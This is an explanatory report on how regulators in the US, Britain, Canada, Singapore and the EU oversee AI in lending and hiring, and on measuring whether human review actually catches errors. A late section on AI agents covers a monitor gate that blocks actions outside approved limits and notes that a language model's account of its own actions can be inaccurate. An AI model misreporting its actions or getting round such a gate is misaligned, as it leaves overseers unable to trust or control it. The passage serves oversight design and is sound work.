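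| Control | What prevents harmful actions | Have an officer approve each freeze |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | Send a named executive monthly figures on freezes |
| Resilience | How the bank contains and repairs a failure | Make sure staff can switch the agent off and undo its freezes the same day |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Plant some bad proposals to see whether officers reject them |

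The framework also includes a method, which the OCC calls illustrative, for sorting uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster lists factors a bank could consider when classifying a use, including the consequences of a decision, how easily the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers, the system's autonomy and how well anyone can explain its output. The agent that proposes freezes would rank well above one that only drafts reminders. Because the effect on customers is counted separately from the financial effect, a small-loan model could rank high even if the bank has little money at stake.

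The OCC holds that AI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations but may make them harder to meet, because complexity, speed and opacity can make it difficult to explain an outcome or detect a violation. So in the OCC's view, a bank owes an applicant the same duty when an AI agent refuses the loan, but it may need more controls to fulfil that duty.

### Human approval or a responsible manager

The OCC's framework distinguishes between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. As Morrison Foerster summarises it, the person on the loop needs both the authority and the "practical ability" to intervene. The appropriate level of human involvement depends on factors such as the possible consequences, how reversible they are and how many cases the system handles.

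A system that makes 10,000 decisions a day can do a lot of damage before anyone notices, which is a reason for more human control. But nobody can review that many files, so requiring a person to approve each decision would lead to routine sign-off, which experiments suggest catches few mistakes. Restricting what the system may do, or making its actions reversible, would often protect people better.

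Some senior officials doubt that human approval is the right control. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

The evidence on reviewers largely supports them when the reviewer sees only what the model saw. Naming a responsible executive won't reveal the woman's missing credit limit either, but it gives one person a strong reason to pay for the validation that could. An executive can't hear 300 appeals a month, so applicants still need someone with the time and authority to look at their files.

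### The state examiners' guide

Most American banks are supervised mainly by a state agency and the FDIC or the Federal Reserve, so the OCC's framework doesn't apply to them. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). In September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a guide to examining AI. It lists questions to ask and documents to request, and it includes risk tiers.

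Examiners "may" use it, so, like the OCC's framework, it helps supervisors without adding a rule for banks. It could still help the many state banks that are far below the $30 billion mark and may have nobody whose main job is checking models. For them, a list of documents the examiner is likely to request may be the most practical guidance they get.

### Models the bank didn't build

Small banks are especially likely to buy their models. The seller may keep the code, training data and method secret, but SR 26-2 applies the same principles to these models as to those a bank builds itself. Someone inside or outside the bank should validate the model, and the bank should understand its design and development data and monitor whether it stays accurate.

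A bank can do part of this without seeing inside the vendor's model. Suppose the vendor predicts that 8% of borrowers who score between 620 and 639 will default. The bank has lent to 5,000 such people, so it expects 400 defaults, but it gets 600. It then knows that the model underestimates risk among its own customers, even if it doesn't know why, and it can raise its cut-off score or complain to the vendor.

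Raising the cut-off protects the bank by refusing more people. But if the model is misreading some files, the bank may be refusing sound applicants because of somebody else's mistake. To check, it would have to change individual entries, such as a missing credit limit, and see how the score changes. It can't do that if the vendor calculates scores from a credit bureau's records and returns only the score.

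Before signing a contract for an AI model, a bank should negotiate access to test it, because the vendor still wants the sale. A large bank can probably insist on this, but a community bank with four branches may have to accept the vendor's terms or do without the model. The small bank should still be responsible for the model it buys, because otherwise banks could escape their duties by buying models instead of building them, and because applicants chose neither the vendor nor the contract. But holding the bank responsible won't give it the information it lacks. Supervisors could help by examining widely used vendors directly or by letting banks share the cost of validating a model.

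SR 26-2 also advises banks to consider aggregate risk, which arises when several models rely on the same data or assumptions. This advice covers the models within one bank, so following it wouldn't reveal that ten lenders had all refused the same applicants because they bought the same score. Only a supervisor or the vendor could compare results across all ten lenders.

### Britain, Canada, Singapore and the EU

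Elsewhere, supervisors have generally kept AI within their existing expectations instead of excluding the newest systems.

In Britain, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority applies supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It covers banks permitted to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need, so many smaller lenders are outside it. Its definition includes models with qualitative outputs, which makes it easier to apply to language models. Firms should also consider controls for important fixed rules that don't count as models. The statement has no separate principles for AI, but a model that is hard to explain or prone to bias may rank as more complex and so need more checking. Each firm must give a senior manager overall responsibility for model risk, which nearly meets the test in American Banker.

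Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, OSFI, published a new version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Until then, a 2017 version applies to deposit-taking institutions. The new version covers insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning. Under it, each institution decides how intensively to check a model based on the model's risk.

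Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), comes closest to stating the parity view. Under its 2018 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, firms should hold AI-driven decisions to at least the same ethical standards as human decisions. Firms are accountable for models they buy as well as models they build, and should explain on request how a customer's data affected a decision. The principles aren't legally binding. In November 2025 MAS proposed guidelines that would go further. All financial institutions would be expected to keep an inventory of their AI uses, including generative AI and agents, and to apply controls throughout each system's life.

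EU insurers face two sets of expectations, depending on what they use AI for. The AI Act treats systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance as high-risk, but the duties for these systems don't start until December 2027. For most other uses, such as pricing car insurance, the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, published an opinion in August 2025. The opinion, addressed to national supervisors, interprets existing insurance law and creates no new duties. Under it, insurers should address fairness, data, records, explanations and human oversight in proportion to the risk, and they remain responsible for systems they buy.

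| Regime | Status | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| US, SR 11-7 | Guidance, replaced in April 2026 | Nothing in principle, since AI that met the definition was a model like any other |
| US, SR 26-2 | Guidance without supervisory criticism | Nothing for older kinds of AI; generative and agentic systems are outside it |
| OCC framework | A resource for examiners | Legal duties stay the same; controls may rise with the consequences |
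| State examiners' guide | Optional for examiners | Examiners may ask questions specific to AI |
| UK, SS1/23 | Supervisory expectations for larger banks | Same principles, with more checking for opaque models |
| Canada, E-23 | Guideline, from May 2027 | AI expressly included, with checks matched to risk |
| Singapore | Voluntary principles, with fuller guidelines proposed in 2025 | At least the human standard, with extra controls under the proposal |
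| EU insurance | Opinion on existing law, plus the AI Act | Existing duties for most uses, stricter ones for life and health pricing |

None of these regimes lowers the standard because a machine makes the decision. The American guidance comes closest because it excludes generative AI, so a bank can move a decision outside the guidance by choosing this newer technology.

### Is lighter guidance better?

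Banks had good reasons to want SR 11-7 changed. Keeping full documentation for hundreds of minor models takes specialists away from the few that could do serious harm. When the OCC (2026) announced the new guidance, it said it wanted the change to reduce "unnecessary burden". Unclear rules can be a burden too. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), whose members include the largest American banks, told the White House's science office that a lack of regulatory clarity creates barriers to using AI.

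Delays in validating a model can also hurt applicants. Suppose a bank gets 100,000 sound applicants a year, and a better model would wrongly refuse 9% of them instead of 10%. If validation takes a year longer than it needs to, the bank wrongly refuses 1,000 more people. But an unvalidated model may not be better, and the bank can't know until somebody tests it.

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, gives another reason why new rules may be unnecessary. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners already have tools for checking that these systems operate safely. That is largely true of testing, monitoring and independent challenge, which all predate AI. But the guidance containing those tools excludes generative systems, which is harder to reconcile with his argument.

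Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks the lighter approach has gone too far, and published a critique of the OCC's framework in November. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), Better Markets says the framework doesn't address the risk that a model will refuse creditworthy people without a clear reason. It also says the OCC has left out the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible, and has been inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

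The first two complaints are somewhat overstated. The framework mentions the difficulty of explaining outcomes, and its governance section covers boards and accountable executives. But according to Morrison Foerster's summary, a board "may" identify those executives, which is weak wording for a basic principle of banking. The complaint about inconsistency is stronger. Examiners shouldn't treat AI as a separate risk category, and banks don't have to define a separate risk appetite for it, yet the governance section suggests that boards may set one.

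Better Markets has also called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. Credit law already entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, so the first proposal would mainly make that duty explicit for AI. Audits would add more, because a bank's own validators, even if independent of the developers, work for a company that loses little when it wrongly refuses a small loan. An outside auditor with access to the model could look for the 600 people a year whose refusals don't show up as a material financial risk.

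## What evidence shows that oversight works?

An outside auditor trying to find those 600 people would probably start with the bank's policy on reviewing refusals, the name of the manager in charge of it, and a log with an officer's signature for every file. All of this paperwork could be genuine even if the officers had missed nearly every mistake.

### Paperwork, activity and results

Evidence about oversight can show that a control exists, that people used it, or that using it changed outcomes for applicants. An examiner could ask a bank for all three kinds of evidence, but the bank could fake them.

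| What the evidence shows | What an examiner could ask for | How a bank could fake it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control exists | The review policy, the responsible manager's name, the officers' authority to reverse a refusal | Adopt a template a week before the visit and name a manager with no budget | Ask an officer to reverse a refusal while the examiner watches |
| It operated | Review logs, case notes, validation reports, committee minutes | Click through the files, paste the same note into each, write the minutes afterwards | Take time stamps directly from the system and search for identical notes |
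| It changed outcomes | Errors caught, models altered or withdrawn, people approved or repaid | Count trivial corrections, or reversals that were themselves wrong | Pick errors at random and follow each one through to the applicant |

A bank can truthfully satisfy the first two rows even though its committee may well have met, "noted" the validation report, and left the model unchanged. Robodebt's tribunals were also a control that existed and operated, but the government kept averaging incomes.

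Dividing staff time by the number of files often exposes token reviews. If the log shows 28 hours of staff time for 10,000 files, each review took about ten seconds on average, however thorough the notes look.

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that Susanne Gaube and colleagues published in March 2026, judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. People can reduce harm by taking over when a system fails, correcting its errors or, most ambitiously, working with it so well that the two outperform either alone. A bank should decide which of these it claims to do, because an officer's ability to process loans by hand during an outage isn't evidence that she can spot a wrong refusal.

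### What a 1% override rate can hide

Suppose the bank's model refuses 10,000 people in a month, including 500 whom the bank would have approved if its records had been right. Only these 500 count as errors here, because the bank can't identify applicants whom the scorecard misjudged from accurate records. Officers review every file and reverse 100 refusals, 60 of them correctly and 40 wrongly.

The override rate is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. The catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers correct, is 60 out of 500, or 12%. Because the officers also add 40 errors, the total falls only from 500 to 480.

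Two other teams could have the same override rate with very different results:

| Team | Errors corrected | Errors added | Override rate | Catch rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's officers | 60 | 40 | 1% | 12% | 480 |
| A more careful team | 95 | 5 | 1% | 19% | 410 |
| People picking files at random | 5 | 95 | 1% | 1% | 590 |

If all errors count equally, review helps only when more than half of the reversals are right. A higher override rate wouldn't prove that oversight works, since a team that picks refusals at random could reverse 1,000 instead of 100 and do ten times the damage. Setting a target would make the rate even less informative, because officers who have to reverse 1% of 10,000 refusals can always find 100 to reverse, whether or not those refusals were wrong.

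The total of 480 errors also combines 440 remaining wrongful refusals with 40 loans that the bank's own rules would have refused. Someone who cares mainly about applicants might consider this a better trade-off than the total suggests.

### Planting known mistakes

The bank can calculate the override rate from its log, but not the catch rate, because it doesn't know there were 500 errors. It could estimate the catch rate by planting errors and counting how many are caught. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

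The bank could plant an error like the woman's by copying an application it had rightly approved, hiding the credit limit from the scorecard, and leaving a card statement in the file that shows the limit. The score would drop to 604, and the refusal would go into an officer's queue. If the officer signed it, the system would hold back the letter.

Suppose the officers catch 12 of 100 planted errors. The best estimate of their catch rate is 12%, but with so few cases luck matters. A standard formula for the 95% interval, with p as the share caught, n as the number planted and z = 1.96, is

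[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives a range of about 7% to 20%. The test is good enough to show that the officers catch fewer than half of these errors, but not to distinguish a team that catches 8% from one that catches 18%. If they caught 48 out of 400 errors, the range would narrow to about 9% to 16%.

The result applies only to the kinds of error the bank planted. A bank that wanted a good score could plant obvious errors, such as an applicant born in 1850, or warn its officers which week the test would run. Planting too many errors would also distort the result, because people notice common problems more easily than rare ones. The bank also has to count how often officers wrongly reverse a refusal, since an officer who reversed every refusal would catch all 100 planted errors.

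A second check of real files avoids some of these problems. If independent reviewers re-examine a random 500 of the 9,900 refusals the officers upheld and find 22 errors, the bank can estimate that the officers missed about 436 (22/500 × 9,900), close to the true figure of 440. Since the officers caught 60, their estimated catch rate is again about 12%. However, the second reviewers may miss the same errors as the officers, which can't happen with planted errors because the bank already knows the answer.

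### When the applicants change

A catch rate measured in March may be out of date by September if different people start applying or the data change. Lenders often track this drift with the population stability index. They sort applicants into bands, compare each band's share now (actual) with its share when they built the model (expected), and add up

(actual − expected) × ln(actual/expected)

over all the bands. Suppose half of the applicants scored above 650 when the bank built the scorecard, and 70% do now. The upper band contributes 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.5), or 0.067. The lower band contributes −0.2 × ln(0.3/0.5), or 0.102. The index is therefore about 0.17. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable and anything above 0.25 as a major shift, so 0.17 calls for a closer look.

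The index would also be 0.17 if 70% of applicants now scored below 650, so it measures the size of a shift but not its direction. It can also stay at zero while the model gets worse, for example if the same mix of applicants defaults twice as often in a recession.

What a bank tracks also matters. If the share of files without a credit limit rises from 2% to 9%, more than four times as many applicants face the woman's problem, but the index for that field is only 0.11, just above the threshold. A bank that tracked only total scores might not notice the change.

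A monthly drift chart is evidence that monitoring took place. It is also evidence that the monitoring achieved nothing if the index stayed above 0.25 for five months and nobody investigated.

### What appeals can reveal

Appeals uncover errors that internal checks miss, because applicants bring evidence the bank doesn't have. Of the 9,900 people whose refusals stood, 440 (4.4%) were wrongly refused. Suppose 300 of the 9,900 appeal and 60 succeed. Their 20% success rate is well above 4.4%, so people with good cases are more likely to appeal. But 380 wrongly refused people still don't have their loans.

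If nobody had appealed, the bank's record would look better, but none of the 440 would have received a remedy. Few appeals may mean that the bank makes few mistakes, that the letter mentioned appeals in small print on the back, or that people assumed a computer couldn't be wrong. A bank can also deliberately keep the number down by requiring a long form or recording appeals as "enquiries".

To find out which explanation is right, the bank could phone a sample of refused applicants and ask whether they knew they could appeal. It could also send in test appeals to see where they end up, and review some refusals that nobody contested. New York State's auditors made similar test calls to check how a city enforced its law on hiring software.

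### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

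For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and candidate notices from only 13. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking New York City's AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. Outsiders can't see whether an employer uses a tool in any of these ways.

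In Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, the journalist Hilke Schellmann calls it a loophole that employers don't have to comply with the law if they can claim some human involvement. An employer can therefore avoid producing evidence about its tool by asserting that people oversee it, without producing evidence of that oversight.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 published audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, the four-fifths level in American employment guidelines. But 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, so the ratios could be too high or too low.

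Missing data on race can greatly change the result. Suppose a tool selects 50% of white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, which gives a ratio of 0.8, but another 50 applicants didn't state their race. In the worst case, all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, which would make the true ratio 0.53. If they were all Black and the tool selected them, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues applied the worst case to each group in turn and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that applicants who didn't state their race resembled those who did, the figure was 28%.

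Some audits contained almost no evidence about the tool. The law allows test data when employers lack enough real data, and at least one audit used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, so its results did not measure the tool. Employers may also pool data, so one employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, which removed the evidence needed to tell whether anything had improved.

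The city's rules are partly to blame. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), they don't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process, or what evidence to collect. An audit of the tool alone can't detect a manager who overrules it only for candidates with foreign names.

### Testing the city's own oversight

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In 2024 it told Columbia News Service that it hadn't received any. This doesn't necessarily mean that employers were complying. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites people to report employers that used a tool without the required audit, but a rejected applicant usually doesn't know that the employer used one. Even those who look for the information struggle. Consumer Reports'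 *New Research* describes a study that concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the notices and audits.

New York State's comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, tested the complaints system and published the results in December 2025. Auditors phoned the city's 311 hotline with complaints about hiring tools, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

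The comptroller's staff also repeated the department's review of 32 companies' published audits. The department had found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were genuine and included the department's one, the department had caught about 6% of them. It had a formal workbook for these reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but it used neither.

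The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. However, it declined to research why there were so few complaints. That is a poor choice, because without knowing the reason, it can't treat the low number as evidence of compliance. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that carries out many of these bias audits, so stricter enforcement would probably bring it business.)

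Enforcement may be getting tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more staff and a research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

Despite its faults, Local Law 144 made oversight easier to check. Researchers found the random scores, and the comptroller found the 17 potential problems, only because employers had to publish something.

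### Britain's algorithm records

The British government requires public bodies to disclose their use of algorithmic tools, instead of requiring employers to audit theirs. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which began as a voluntary scheme in 2021, a public body fills in a template describing a tool, why it uses the tool and how the tool works. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026). Public bodies can withhold information for reasons such as law enforcement, commercial interests or the risk that people will game the system.

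Publication was slow until the government made it compulsory for central departments, a step it announced in February 2024. Even then, departments didn't act immediately because they first had to find out which tools they had, as Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* points out. There were roughly eighty records by 2025 and 125 by April 2026. That month, *Designing transparency for government AI* reported that departments had met a target to publish records for all the tools they had identified by March 2025.

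The records cover a wide range of systems. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025) highlights, among others, one for a tool that helps inspectors choose which vehicle-testing garages to visit and one for the supercomputer used to produce the weather forecast.

A record shows that a tool exists and what its owner intends it to do. A journalist or a claimant's lawyer can use it to ask better questions, which is valuable because only 18% of the countries in the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) require governments to disclose such systems. But a record could describe a review process accurately without showing how many mistakes the reviewers catch. In March 2026 the government evaluated how well the records increase public understanding and trust, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the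 open*. Trust is a risky measure of success, because people could trust a tool that makes serious mistakes. Readers would learn more if each record had to include the number of decisions reversed each year.

Registers also depend on what agencies choose to report. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a New York City inventory that relies on agencies to report the tools they use. An auditor could compare such a register with software invoices, which agencies have less reason to leave incomplete.

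### New ways to document oversight

Several proposals from 2026 would require institutions to describe their oversight in enough detail for someone to test it. Crick suggests three tests for human involvement. Roughly, the reviewer must be able to change the result in practice (controllability), have permission to do so (authority), and work within a system that lets the affected person challenge the result (contestability). An examiner could check each of these with a live demonstration.

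Institutions can use the more detailed template in *Keeping an Eye on AI* to record what signals overseers receive, how often they look, who decides, and what they can do about a problem. When the researchers filled it in for a hiring system, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight. Each might therefore leave a problem to the other, a risk that an organisation chart could easily have obscured.

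The template also separates checks on single cases from "systemic" oversight, in which people look for patterns and change the system. The loan model shows why a bank should report the two separately. If the rule about missing limits wrongly refuses 600 people a year, changing it would prevent 50 errors a month. The officers correct 60 errors a month, which takes 2,500 hours at 15 minutes a file.

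These proposals make evidence easier to collect, but a completed template doesn't show that oversight works. The researchers tried their template on four examples, including air traffic control and insulin delivery, to see whether it was practical and useful. They didn't measure whether institutions that use it catch more errors.

### When software declines to decide

Another form of oversight is to have software withhold a decision when it has too little evidence, so that a person can look further. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested this on job interviews. A language model judged written answers against three criteria for each skill, and the system could advance or reject the candidate, or defer the decision.

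The strictest version advanced a candidate only if it found a supporting quotation for each of the three criteria, and rejected one only if a quotation showed poor practice. An incomplete answer therefore led to a deferral, whereas Michigan's MiDAS system treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud. The strictest version also had a stability check, which compared three wordings of what was meant to be the same answer and deferred all three if they led to different decisions.

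In the final test of 216 answers, three of the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Answers decided | Decisions that disagreed with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores only | 71% | 3 of 154 (1.9%) |
| Evidence for each criterion | 93% | 9 of 200 (4.5%) |
| Evidence, checked quotations and stability | 85% | 7 of 184 (3.8%) |

The numerical scores look best in the last column, but that method left 62 answers undecided and may have done well by avoiding the difficult ones. A disagreement rate, like an override rate, means little on its own.

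The stability check was poor at finding doubtful decisions in this test. It withheld 11 more decisions, and 10 of them had agreed with the reference. It did much better in an earlier round, when 11 of the 26 decisions it withheld had disagreed with the reference. An employer would need to run the same count on its own candidates before presenting withheld decisions as a safeguard, because each one takes somebody's time and may delay a job offer.

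The results don't show how the method would work in real hiring. AI wrote all 540 answers in the study and helped produce the reference decisions, so a "disagreement" with those decisions isn't necessarily a mistake. Alsayed mainly contributes a way to count the good decisions a safeguard blocks as well as the bad ones.

### What counts as one decision by an agent?

All these rates need a denominator. Choosing one is easy for a scorecard, since each application produces one decision. It is harder for the loan-servicing agent, which takes many steps before it proposes to freeze an account.

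Suppose the bank's agent takes 40 steps in each case and gets 99% of them right. If errors are independent, about 67% of cases (0.99⁴⁰) will contain no error. The bank could truthfully report that 1% of steps are wrong or that about a third of cases contain a mistake. Neither figure shows how many customers the agent treated wrongly, because many mistakes will be harmless, such as a clumsy sentence in a draft that the agent later rewrites.

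Reviewing every step would require 12,000 checks a day. Reviewing only the final proposal is feasible, but a freeze may look reasonable to the reviewer even though it depends on a payment the agent credited to the wrong account 35 steps earlier. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which several agents interact.

The most sensible unit of oversight is probably the action that affects someone, such as a freeze or a letter, together with the facts that led to it. *Pramana* (2026) proposes that the agent's system log each claim with its source, so that an auditor wouldn't have to reconstruct the decision afterwards. This would help a reviewer find the misplaced payment, but it wouldn't reveal errors in the source itself. Even a perfect log could trace the woman's 95% credit use to a credit report without showing that the report was incomplete.

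*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a gate between an AI agent and the outside world. A separately governed monitor would block any consequential action outside limits that people had approved in advance, and a person would have to authorise a restart. Ahn hasn't built the system and reports no results, but a gate is at least easy to test, because an examiner can tell the agent to exceed its limits and check whether the action is blocked.

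Planted errors also work for testing oversight of agents, if the bank plants them early in the task. It could put a payment in the wrong account at step 3 and record whether anyone stops the account freeze that follows at step 40. The bank should take its evidence from the software that carries out the actions rather than from the agent's summary, since a language model's description of its behaviour can be wrong.

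### An evidence file for the loan model

A bank could fit the most useful evidence about its loan model on one page. This example covers one month and uses made-up figures throughout:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Who answers for the model? | Ruth Adler, head of personal lending, approved the cut-off of 620 and can suspend the model on her own authority. |
| Did the reviews happen? | Officers reviewed all 10,000 refusals in 2,500 hours, according to system time stamps. They opened the credit report in 94% of files. |
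| What did officers change? | They reversed 100 refusals. A second check found 60 reversals right and 40 wrong. |
| What did they miss? | They caught 12 of 100 planted errors (95% interval: 7% to 20%). A check of 500 upheld refusals found 22 wrong, which suggests about 436 in total. |
| Have the data changed? | Files without a credit limit rose from 2% to 9%, an index of 0.11. Adler ordered an investigation the same week. |
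| Do men and women get similar results? | The approval rate for women was 0.93 of the rate for men. The bank doesn't know the sex of 4% of applicants. |
| Do people know they can appeal? | 300 people appealed and 60 succeeded. Of 200 refused applicants the bank phoned, 70 knew they could appeal. Of 20 test appeals, 17 reached the right team. |
| What did the bank change? | It stopped substituting the highest past balance for a missing limit, and now asks the applicant for a card statement. It also moved the right to appeal to the top of the letter. |
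| Whom did it put right? | It rescored a year of refusals and wrote to 600 people. It has lent to 350 of them, while 90 no longer wanted a loan and 160 haven't replied. |

This file makes the bank look worse than a competitor that reports only a 1% override rate, so few banks would publish one voluntarily. A supervisor could remove that disadvantage by asking every lender for the same rows. The supervisor could also supply the planted errors, so that banks couldn't choose easy ones.
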